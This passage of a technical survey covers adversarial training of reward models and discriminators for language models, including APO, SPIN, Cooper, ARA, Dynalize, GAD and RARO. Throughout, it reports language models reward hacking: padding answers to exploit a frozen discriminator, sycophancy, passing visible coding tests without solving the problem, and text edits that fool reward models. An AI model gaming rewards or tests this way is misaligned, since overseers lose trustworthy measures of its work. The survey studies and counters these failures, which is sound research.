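$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y_p)-r(y_\pi))\big] - \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))\big]$$

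where $y_p$ is a reference answer and $y_\pi$ the language model's answer to the same query. Training goes as follows:

1. Collect reference answers to 20,000 queries. The researchers couldn't afford human-written answers, so they used GPT-4's.
2. Sample the current language model's answers to the same queries.
3. Train a reward model with the two losses, using existing human comparisons for the second.
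4. Hold the reward model fixed, sample four responses to each of 66,000 other prompts, and update the language model using their scores.
5. Return to step 2.

The queries and human comparisons came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. This table shows how often each reward model predicted the human choice in unseen pairs. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies.

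| Reward model's training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| APO, first round | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO, third round | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| APO with the raw difference instead of Bradley–Terry | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| APO without human comparisons | 56.6% | 0.167 |

Without the human comparisons, the reward model's accuracy is not far above the 50% of random guessing, and the researchers judged that model too poor to use.

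The researchers updated a 7-billion-parameter model based on LLaMA-2 in three ways: rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its highest-scoring responses; RRHF, which trains it to rank responses by score; and DPO. A separate reward model, trained on the dataset's full training set, scored the results. The starting model scored 0.99.

| Update method | Score, usual reward model | Score, APO | Wins against starting model, usual | Wins, APO |
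|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1.23 | 1.27 | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| RRHF | 1.75 | 1.81 | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| DPO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 68.9% | 74.2% |

APO helped every method, but RRHF and DPO ran for only one round. Their reward model was trained on the starting model's answers and then stayed fixed, so the largest gains came from a better reward model rather than from repeated adversarial updates. Rejection sampling ran for three rounds, during which APO's lead grew. When the researchers kept updating one reward model instead of training a new one each round, its calibration error reached 0.093 and the language model's training failed in the third round.

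### When the other writer is not better

In the first loss, the reward model is a discriminator that separates GPT-4's answers from the language model's. Its ideal score is again $\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$, up to a constant for each prompt, which measures how typical a response is of GPT-4. Here are the ideal scores for two features, with invented frequencies:

| Feature | GPT-4's answers | Model's answers | Ideal score |
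|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 70% | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 10% | 30% | −1.10 |
| Friendly opening | 60% | 5% | +2.48 |
| No friendly opening | 40% | 95% | −0.87 |

If the two features are independent, their scores add up. A wrong answer with a friendly opening gets +1.39, and a correct answer without one gets −0.61. The discriminator's scores correctly reflect that correct answers are more typical of GPT-4, but a friendly opening is a much stronger clue that GPT-4 wrote the answer.

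Suppose the model then improves until 95% of its answers are correct, while the reference answers stay at 90%. The ideal score becomes −0.05 for a correct answer and +0.69 for a mistake, so the discriminator rewards mistakes. Treating a response as worse because GPT-4 didn't write it is therefore reasonable only while GPT-4 is clearly better and its advantage is easier to detect than its style. The human comparisons in APO's second loss counteract both problems, since people judged which response was better without regard to who wrote it.

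### SPIN: the language model as its own discriminator

SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), needs neither a reward model nor human comparisons. In round $t$, the current model $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to a prompt that already has a demonstration $y$. The next model minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right)\right]$$

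The loss is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred response, the model's own response as the rejected one, and the previous model as the reference. The log-ratio between the new and old models serves as the discriminator, so updating the discriminator also updates the generator.

A sufficiently flexible model that fully minimises this loss becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

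where $p$ is now the distribution of demonstrations. Each round therefore has the same solution as reinforcement learning with the ideal logit as the reward and a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, but the reference model changes from round to round. In the two-sentence language, repeated rounds with $\lambda = 2$ lower A's share from 90% to 75%, 63% and 57%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it swings between 10% and 90% forever, although stopping each round early would reduce the overshoot.

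Training stops changing the model only when $\pi_t = p$, at which point its responses are indistinguishable from the demonstrations. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the model to the quality of the demonstrations. Maximum likelihood training also aims for $p$, so any advantage over ordinary fine-tuning has to come from how training approaches $p$ with limited data.

### Using rules to decide what counts as better

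Later methods connect the reward model more directly to quality. *GAPO* (2025) pairs a response with one prompt whose requirements it meets and another whose requirements it violates, much as Dai and colleagues used captions written for other images. This works only for explicit requirements.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems, where a program can often check the final answer. The program rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects many correct ones because of their format. On a benchmark, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 63% of all correct responses. *Cooper* therefore relies on the program's acceptances to train a more flexible reward model, which receives the question, the reference answer and the response.

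Cooper trains the language model with GRPO on the reward model's scores. For each question, it picks one accepted response and has another copy of the starting language model rewrite that response to reach a wrong answer. It then trains the reward model to score the original higher than the rewrite. The negatives aren't mistakes made by the language model being trained, so this isn't adversarial training in the usual sense.

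The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Checking program as reward | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The averages come from the five individual scores. The paper prints 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed reward model, which doesn't match them.)

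With the fixed reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 as test accuracy collapsed, even though the reward model had scored 89.4% on the benchmark, compared with 79.9% for the checking program. Accuracy on a static test is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward will stay reliable during training. With Cooper's updates, the reward model's benchmark accuracy hardly changed, but test accuracy didn't collapse. The result was only about half a point better than using the program alone, so the learned reward adds little on problems that a program can check.

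### Adversarial examples before training

Cooper's reward model changes throughout the language model's training. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues instead trained the reward model on adversarial examples and then left it fixed. In their method, Adv-RM, a second language model learns to write poor, unusual responses that score highly, and the reward model then trains on them, according to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026).

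Tamber and colleagues altered existing responses instead. They made small spelling and word changes, swapped words using the reward model's gradients, and inserted unrelated sentences. If an altered response $\tilde y$ scored higher than the original $y$, the reward model received an extra loss of

$$\max\big(0,\; r(\tilde y)-r(y)\big)^2$$

They combined this with small disturbances to the word vectors. In tests, an attacker had up to 512 steps to make a rejected response score higher than the preferred one:

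| Attack | Success, ordinary reward model | Success, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Small spelling and word changes | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The training barely lowered the success rate of the third attack, which it did not include, but it raised the average number of steps that attack needed from 49 to 83. Training against one kind of alteration often gave little protection against another.

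The benefit in RLHF was also modest. An AI judge preferred responses from the model trained with the hardened reward model in 46.1% of comparisons, and responses from the model trained with the ordinary one in 39.9%. At a weaker KL penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The language model also stayed closer to its starting point when trained with the hardened reward model. Real training can produce many kinds of exploit that don't resemble a small edit, which may explain why the improvement wasn't larger.

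Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use a language model to look for exploits in the reward model. Their method, ARA, first trains two networks against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker learns to write high-scoring responses, and the Auditor learns to tell these exploits from good responses using the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit.

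As in earlier adversarial training, the Hacker and the Auditor must be kept in balance. ARA updates the Auditor only when the Hacker is fooling it, much as Lamb and colleagues stopped updating their discriminator when it became too accurate. ARA also replays old exploits and trains the Hacker against a slowly changing copy of the Auditor.

The Auditor then stays fixed while a new language model trains on the reward

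$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine. It averaged 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploits in one test. With $\gamma = 2$, responses with these values would keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The formula requires positive rewards, since a small $A$ would otherwise turn a score of −5 into something close to zero and make a bad response more attractive.

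These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means passing a coding task's visible tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Test gaming | Code that passes unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
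| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced exploitation but made the model less helpful, whereas ARA kept nearly all of PPO's helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses helped less than adding the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to retraining being a one-time fix, while the Auditor checks every response. But the retrained reward model also scores every response, and by then the Auditor is no longer being updated either. The Auditor probably helped more because it trained for many rounds against a Hacker trained to evade it, and because it is a separate network that only has to detect exploits.

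Auditors gave weaker protection against kinds of exploit they had not been trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 to 178 tokens but lowered test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%.

### Writing new penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the reward model fixed but keep adding corrections to it. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses every five training steps. It looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add one written penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

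$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. Penalties that no sampled response triggers drop off the list.

Baldo and colleagues trained a model on clinical counselling and another on creative writing, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. External benchmarks measured quality:

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score near the end |
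|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising as quality fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Most of these patterns are harmless in a single response, so a judge that evaluates one response at a time could easily miss them. The language model that writes the penalties receives many responses together, as Shetty and colleagues' discriminator received captions in sets.

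Dynalize has to penalise a habit before it becomes universal, because GRPO cancels out a penalty that every response in a group triggers. It also can't penalise a habit that the penalty writer doesn't recognise. Quality still declined somewhat after its peak, so Dynalize slowed over-optimization without ending it. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. However, a different judge, Kimi K3, gave Dynalize a larger final lead (4.06 against 3.54).

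Baldo and colleagues also used the discovered habits to retrain the counselling reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. Each new pair matched a high-scoring response that triggered no penalty with one that triggered a penalty. The reward model's accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new language model using only the retrained reward model, quality again rose and then fell, and the exploits Dynalize found were mostly different from the earlier ones.

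This is good evidence that one round of adversarial examples may only redirect a language model to other weaknesses in the reward model. Baldo and colleagues didn't test repeated retraining during the run, which is closer to what Cooper does. For counselling, repeated retraining would require new comparisons that reflect quality, and no program can check a counsellor's reply the way Cooper's program checks a mathematics answer.

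## Generative adversarial distillation: learning from a teacher's text alone

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD) so that a small student model could learn from a stronger teacher that provides only text. GAD updates its discriminator at every training step without human comparisons, whereas APO retrained its reward model for only a few rounds and needed such comparisons to keep it accurate.

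Commercial models usually give users only text. Users of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, for example, can pay for its answers but can't see the next-word probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. The standard alternative is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, but this gives the student no feedback on its own writing, which GAD gets from a discriminator.

### How GAD trains the student

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which turns the internal state at the last token into a score $D(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For each prompt the student writes eight answers $y_1,\dots,y_8$, and the discriminator compares each with the teacher's answer $y_T$ using the Bradley–Terry loss:

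$$-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_i)\big)$$

GRPO then trains the student with $D(x,y_i)$ as the reward and a very weak KL penalty.

Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and four student answers score 1, 0, 0 and −1. GRPO turns the student's scores into rewards of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The teacher's score doesn't affect these rewards, so they can't shrink to almost nothing as TextGAIL's did when the human text scored much higher. They are still only useful if the differences between the student's scores reflect differences in quality.

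Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. In the first of three passes through this data, a warm-up, the student learns the teacher's answers by supervised fine-tuning while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart. The other two passes, about 1,600 updates in total, are adversarial training.

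To evaluate a student, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and rated both answers from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means equal ratings. If GPT-4o's answer gets an 8, one point of the score corresponds to about 0.3 rating points. "Other sets" in this table is the average of Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna, three test sets with prompts from other sources.

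| Student | LMSYS: before | Fine-tuned | GAD | Other sets: before | Fine-tuned | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |
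| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | – | – | 49.8 | – | – |

GAD beat fine-tuning for every student on every test set, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Fine-tuning gave the Qwen models little improvement on the other sets. The fine-tuned 14B student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did, yet scored lower, so it may have copied phrasing more than substance. With Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher for the two Llama students, GAD won seven of eight comparisons.

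### Keeping the two networks in balance

Removing either half of the warm-up hurt the 7B student:

| Training | LMSYS | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No generator warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| No discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |

If the student skips its warm-up, its answers are at first so unlike GPT-5-Chat's that the discriminator separates them easily. This is a mild form of discriminator dominance, since the student kept most of its gain on the other test sets. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up did more damage. The discriminator then started from the original Qwen model, while the student had already learned to imitate the teacher. Ye and colleagues found that the discriminator's feedback gave the student too little information, and the student performed slightly worse than one trained by fine-tuning.

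A larger discriminator didn't help. Pairing the 3B student with a 7B discriminator lowered its LMSYS score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 14B discriminator lowered the 7B student's from 50.8 to 50.5. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adapted the idea to robot control. Its student didn't improve when the discriminator reached 99.8% accuracy, although weakening the discriminator didn't help either.

The choice of loss mattered about as much as the warm-up. With the ordinary two-class loss, the 3B student scored 47.9 on LMSYS, only 0.4 above fine-tuning. That loss trains the discriminator to produce scores that are comparable across all prompts, whereas GRPO uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, which are closer to what the Bradley–Terry loss trains.

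### What happened when the discriminator stopped learning

Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They fine-tuned the student for one pass, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as a fixed reward for training the student further. After about 300 updates, the student was exploiting the reward by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GPT-5-Chat's answers to the LMSYS test prompts average 329 tokens. Training stayed stable to the end when the discriminator kept learning, and the researchers report "no sign of reward hacking".

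A tiny difference in the data could have started this. Most of the fine-tuned students wrote answers averaging about 320 tokens, slightly shorter than the teacher's. If both models' answer lengths followed normal distributions with the same spread, the ideal discriminator's logit would rise linearly with length. It would be higher for a 1,300-token answer than for a 400-token one, even if the teacher almost never wrote either. While the discriminator is still being trained, it receives long answers as negatives as soon as the student writes them, and their scores fall.

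The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the frozen discriminator had also been trained for two passes on a student that never changed. But Cooper's fixed reward model failed in much the same way, so the general finding seems reliable.

### Longer answers and the choice of checkpoint

The claim that GAD avoids reward hacking altogether is less well supported. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 updates and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths. A run that drifted toward very long answers could therefore still yield a good result from an earlier checkpoint. The GAD run they compare with the frozen discriminator was stable, but we can't tell how often this rule affected the results of other runs. GPT-4o also both selected the checkpoints and graded them, which inflates scores somewhat, although the fine-tuned models were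 selected the same way.

GAD's students write longer responses than their teacher. On LMSYS they averaged 372 to 439 tokens, compared with 318 to 329 for the fine-tuned students. An ideal discriminator would have pushed them back toward the teacher's average of 329. Ye and colleagues say that GAD preserves the original model's typical response length. That roughly fits the 14B student on Vicuna, where it went from 475 tokens before training to 500, but not on LMSYS, where it went from 322 to 439.

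GPT-4o's instructions list "level of detail" among the rating criteria, so extra length may have raised the scores directly. The 14B student outscored its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on all four test sets. A perfect imitation would only tie with the teacher, so something other than resemblance must be contributing to the student's scores.

Human raters, like GPT-4o, preferred GAD. In almost all comparisons with the original and fine-tuned models, GAD won more than 50% of the time and lost less than 30%. These results support a real improvement, but people may also prefer longer answers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to length.

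### Independent tests of GAD

Baseten, a company that sells AI infrastructure, trained Qwen3-4B on 20,000 answers from GPT-5.2. Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* (2026) reports that answer lengths stayed stable over 2,400 adversarial updates and that GPT-4o rated the student's answers higher than after the warm-up alone. At the start of the warm-up, the discriminator scored the student's answers above the teacher's.

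However, Baseten changed the method. It updated only the discriminator's output layer during the adversarial phase. During the warm-up, it capped the length of the student's answers at slightly above that of the longest teacher answer in the batch, so that the student couldn't earn a higher reward by padding its answers. Baseten didn't test what these changes contributed. The baseline also received only 100 fine-tuning updates, so the comparison doesn't show that GAD beats fine-tuning given the same amount of training.

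Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, reran GAD on students of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. With GPT-5 as the teacher, GAD beat fine-tuning in 14 of 16 comparisons, but the smallest student, Llama-3.2-1B, scored lower with GAD on LMSYS (42.6 against 43.0) and SelfInst. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the 3B Qwen student had a higher average score with GAD than with fine-tuning, but its answers beat the reference less often (50.1% of the time, against 54.7%).

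Cui and colleagues also found a conflict between the discriminator's loss and GRPO. In the earlier example, the teacher's answer scored 2 and the student's scored 1, 0, 0 and −1. The Bradley–Terry loss for that group is 0.154. If all four student answers scored 0 instead, the loss would fall to 0.127, but GRPO could learn nothing from them. They prove that, for a given average student score, the loss is always lowest when the scores are equal. In a full GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 15% of the overall spread in rewards, and this share didn't shrink during training.

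The proposed remedy, GRGC, adds a penalty that pushes each group's sorted scores toward the spacing of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It then stretches the larger differences before GRPO uses them. The penalty forces the discriminator to score the eight answers differently even if they are equally good, but the 3B Qwen student's LMSYS score still rose from 48.4 to 50.2. The 1.5B student also improved, and its answers averaged 336 tokens, compared with 396 under GAD, so GAD's extra length wasn't necessary for a high score.

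Some of their tests need no judge, because a program checks the answers. These are the accuracies for the 1.5B student:

| Test | Training material | Before | Fine-tuned | GAD | GRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | Conversations | 46.4% | 39.8% | 44.0% | 49.6% |
| Instruction following (IFEval, strict) | Conversations | – | 54.6% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Minerva Math | Mathematics | 11.4% | 14.0% | 15.1% | 17.7% |
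| Gaokao mathematics | Mathematics | 43.5% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 49.1% |

GAD lowered the student's Math500 score, though by less than fine-tuning did. Only 3.4% of the training prompts involved mathematics, so the teacher's general style was much easier to learn than its reasoning. Training on mathematics gave GAD a small lead, which can't be due to a judge preferring long answers.

### Why the reward keeps moving

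Updating the discriminator prevents the worst exploitation, but the score it should learn keeps changing. That ideal score is again the logarithm of a density ratio, up to a constant for each prompt that GRPO removes. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a paper from Meta AI, that this ratio compares the teacher's distribution with that of the negatives. In GAD the negatives come from the current student, so the ratio changes with every update.

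The discriminator can also forget how to recognise errors that the student has stopped making. Suppose the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The new negatives are all refusals, so the discriminator is no longer trained to recognise invented facts, even though the student could easily go back to them.

Ma and colleagues keep some of the old negatives. If $g_t$ is the current student's distribution and $h_t$ that of its recent past answers, the discriminator trains against

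$$q_t=(1-\rho)\,g_t+\rho\,h_t$$

The paper's example has two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time, and the current student writes it only 20% of the time. If all the negatives come from the current student, A's ideal score exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = 2.77. If half the negatives come from past students ($\rho = 0.5$), and those students wrote A half the time, the negatives are 35% A and 65% B. The gap then shrinks to log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = 2.01.

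The benefit is clearer one step later. Suppose the student overshoots and writes A 90% of the time, while the stored answers are still half A:

| Student's share of A | Gap, current negatives only | Gap, half past negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 | 2.01 |
| 90% | −0.81 | 0.54 |

Past negatives make the reward steadier, so the mixed reward moves less than half as far. But they also make it out of date. In the second row it has the wrong sign, because it still favours A when the student already writes too much of it.

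The example has only two kinds of answer, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes gaps of 2.77 and 2.01 produce exactly the same update. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that past negatives affect the student only if they change the order or relative spacing of its answers, which requires a more varied group or a change of sign.

They also prove that mixing lowers the reward's average squared error, measured against the ideal score for the current student, under three conditions:

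1. Training on current negatives alone gives the correct reward on average.
2. Mixing in past negatives lowers the variance of the learned reward by at least some amount $\Delta$.
3. The squared bias that the past negatives introduce is smaller than $\Delta$.

This follows almost directly from the fact that squared error is variance plus squared bias. If mixing cuts the variance from 1.0 to 0.6, the total error falls to 0.85 with a squared bias of 0.25 but rises to 1.1 with a squared bias of 0.5. The proof doesn't show which case applies to real training. The first condition is also an optimistic assumption for a finite network whose target has just changed.

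### Persistent negatives in practice

The method stores 4,096 recent comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's answer and a past student answer. The store covers about 16 updates, which keeps out badly outdated answers. Half of each discriminator batch comes from it, compared with 1% in ColdGANs, where the old samples made little difference. The stored comparisons replace new ones in the batch, so the amount of discriminator training stays the same. The student trains only on its current answers.

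Ma and colleagues trained two students on GPT-5-Chat's answers, with three random seeds for each method. Three judges scored the results. These are averages over the same four test sets:

| Student | Judge | Fine-tuned | GAD | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
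| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Persistent negatives improved on GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average, and scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. Those combinations share prompts and answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments. The table also provides another independent test of GAD, whose lead over fine-tuning ranges from 0.1 to 2.4 points depending on the student and the judge.

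In one run, Ma and colleagues tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the current student's. With GAD, this accuracy fell below 50% six times in 748 updates, with a low of 41%. With persistent negatives, it fell below 50% once, to 46%. When accuracy is below 50%, the discriminator scores the student's answer higher in most comparisons, so the student is probably exploiting a weakness that the next updates correct. However, each discriminator was trained against a different student, so the steadier accuracy could be due to either the discriminator or the student. Accuracy averaged about 90% with both methods, so neither student had come close to matching GPT-5-Chat.

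### A rival that never refreshes its negatives

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the student without a discriminator. They record the student's answer to each prompt before fine-tuning it on the teacher's answers. They then apply DPO, with the teacher's answer as the preferred response and the student's recorded answer as the rejected one. Training a 7B student this way took about 4 hours, compared with 40 for GAD.

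SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average lead of 0.9 points. But Chen and colleagues didn't rerun GAD, and their students always chose the most probable word, while GAD's students sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The difference in how words were chosen could account for part of the gap.

Chen and colleagues' test of fresh negatives seems to contradict the frozen-discriminator experiment. When they replaced the recorded answers with new ones from the partly trained student after 100 updates, the 3B Qwen student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5. Replacing them after 200 updates lowered it to 47.8. They explain that the improved student's answers are no longer reliably worse than the teacher's, so the student learns less from rejecting them.

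The two results are compatible because the students train on different text. GAD's student writes new answers during training, and the highest-scoring ones are reinforced. It can therefore start producing 1,300-token answers, which a frozen discriminator has never scored before. SODA's student learns only from a fixed set of answers and never searches for higher-scoring ones.

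## RARO and R-AIRL: learning to reason from demonstrations

GAD's students learned their teacher's style more easily than its reasoning. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers usually train them with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. Many tasks, such as analytical writing, have no verifier but do have plenty of examples of good answers.

These examples rarely include the reasoning that led to the answer. Maximum likelihood training would raise the probability of the answer, but that probability is too hard to compute without the reasoning. A discriminator avoids this problem because it only has to judge the answer. Cai and colleagues use a discriminator, which they call the critic, in RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). "Relativistic" means that the critic compares two answers instead of judging one.

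### One model writes the answers and judges them

RARO gives both jobs to a single language model, with a different prompt for each. A training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, reasoning before each one.
2. The critic receives each answer together with the expert's, without labels. It reasons in writing, then picks one of the two or outputs "tie".
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
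4. The critic also practises on a separate set of pairs. Half contain current answers and half contain answers stored from earlier steps. It earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie (0.5 on poetry) and 0 otherwise.
5. One GRPO update trains the model on both jobs. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before its rewards are useful.

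### Why the critic needs two answers and a tie

Cai and colleagues first considered a critic that reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy". Suppose a mathematics question has one correct answer, which the expert always gives. If the policy is right half the time, then in a sample of 100 expert answers and 100 policy answers, the correct answer appears 100 times with the label "expert" and 50 times with the label "policy". The critic can learn that the correct answer usually comes from the expert. Once the policy is right 90% of the time, the counts are 100 and 90, so a correct answer is almost as likely to come from the policy as from the expert. When the policy is always right, no critic can do better than guessing.

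The policy's rewards then become noise. If the policy writes 16 equally good answers and the critic scores them at random, about eight get a reward of 1 and eight get 0. GRPO makes the first group more likely and the second less likely, with updates as large as if eight answers were right and eight were wrong.

With the expert's answer beside it, the critic has a reference even when the policy is very good. A tie also gives it something better to do than guess. If it would pick the expert's answer with probability $c$, choosing earns $c$ on average and a tie earns 0.55, so a tie pays more whenever $c$ is below 0.55. The first row of this table assumes that the critic recognises the expert's answer 95% of the time:

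| Policy's answer | Critic's best output | Critic's average reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The expert's answer | 0.95 | 0.05 on average |
| As good as the expert's | "Tie" | 0.55 | 0.6 every time |
| As good as the expert's, with no tie allowed | A guess | 0.5 | 0 or 1 at random |

If all 16 answers match the expert's, each earns 0.6. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which leaves zero for every answer, so the policy doesn't change. If some answers are wrong, they earn 0.05, and GRPO reinforces the ones that earn 0.6.

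The critic is prompted to pick the correct answer or the better poem, but it is rewarded only for picking the expert's. The two tasks are equivalent in mathematics as long as the expert is right, but they can differ in poetry, because the critic can earn as much reward by recognising any habits that distinguish the policy's poems as by judging literary quality.

### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poems

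Countdown is a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems, and RARO used only their final answers. The poetry data contains about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each.

The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one. The "likelihood reward" column shows results for reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning if the model then assigns a high probability to the expert's answer.

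| Task and model size | Before | Fine-tuned | Likelihood reward | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 2.2% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 7.8% | – |
| Poetry, 3B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 17.2% | – |
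| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, the improvement came from longer reasoning. RARO solved 33.1% of the puzzles with 256 tokens of reasoning and 61.3% with 4,096 tokens, while the fine-tuned model solved 40.7% at every length. In one example, RARO's policy tries 19 combinations that fail before it finds one that works.

RARO came within about 3 points of the verifier on Countdown but trailed it by 7 to 10 points on DeepMath. A critic can check a Countdown solution with a little arithmetic, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. In one DeepMath example, the critic works out a double integral, gets π, and picks the answer that matches.

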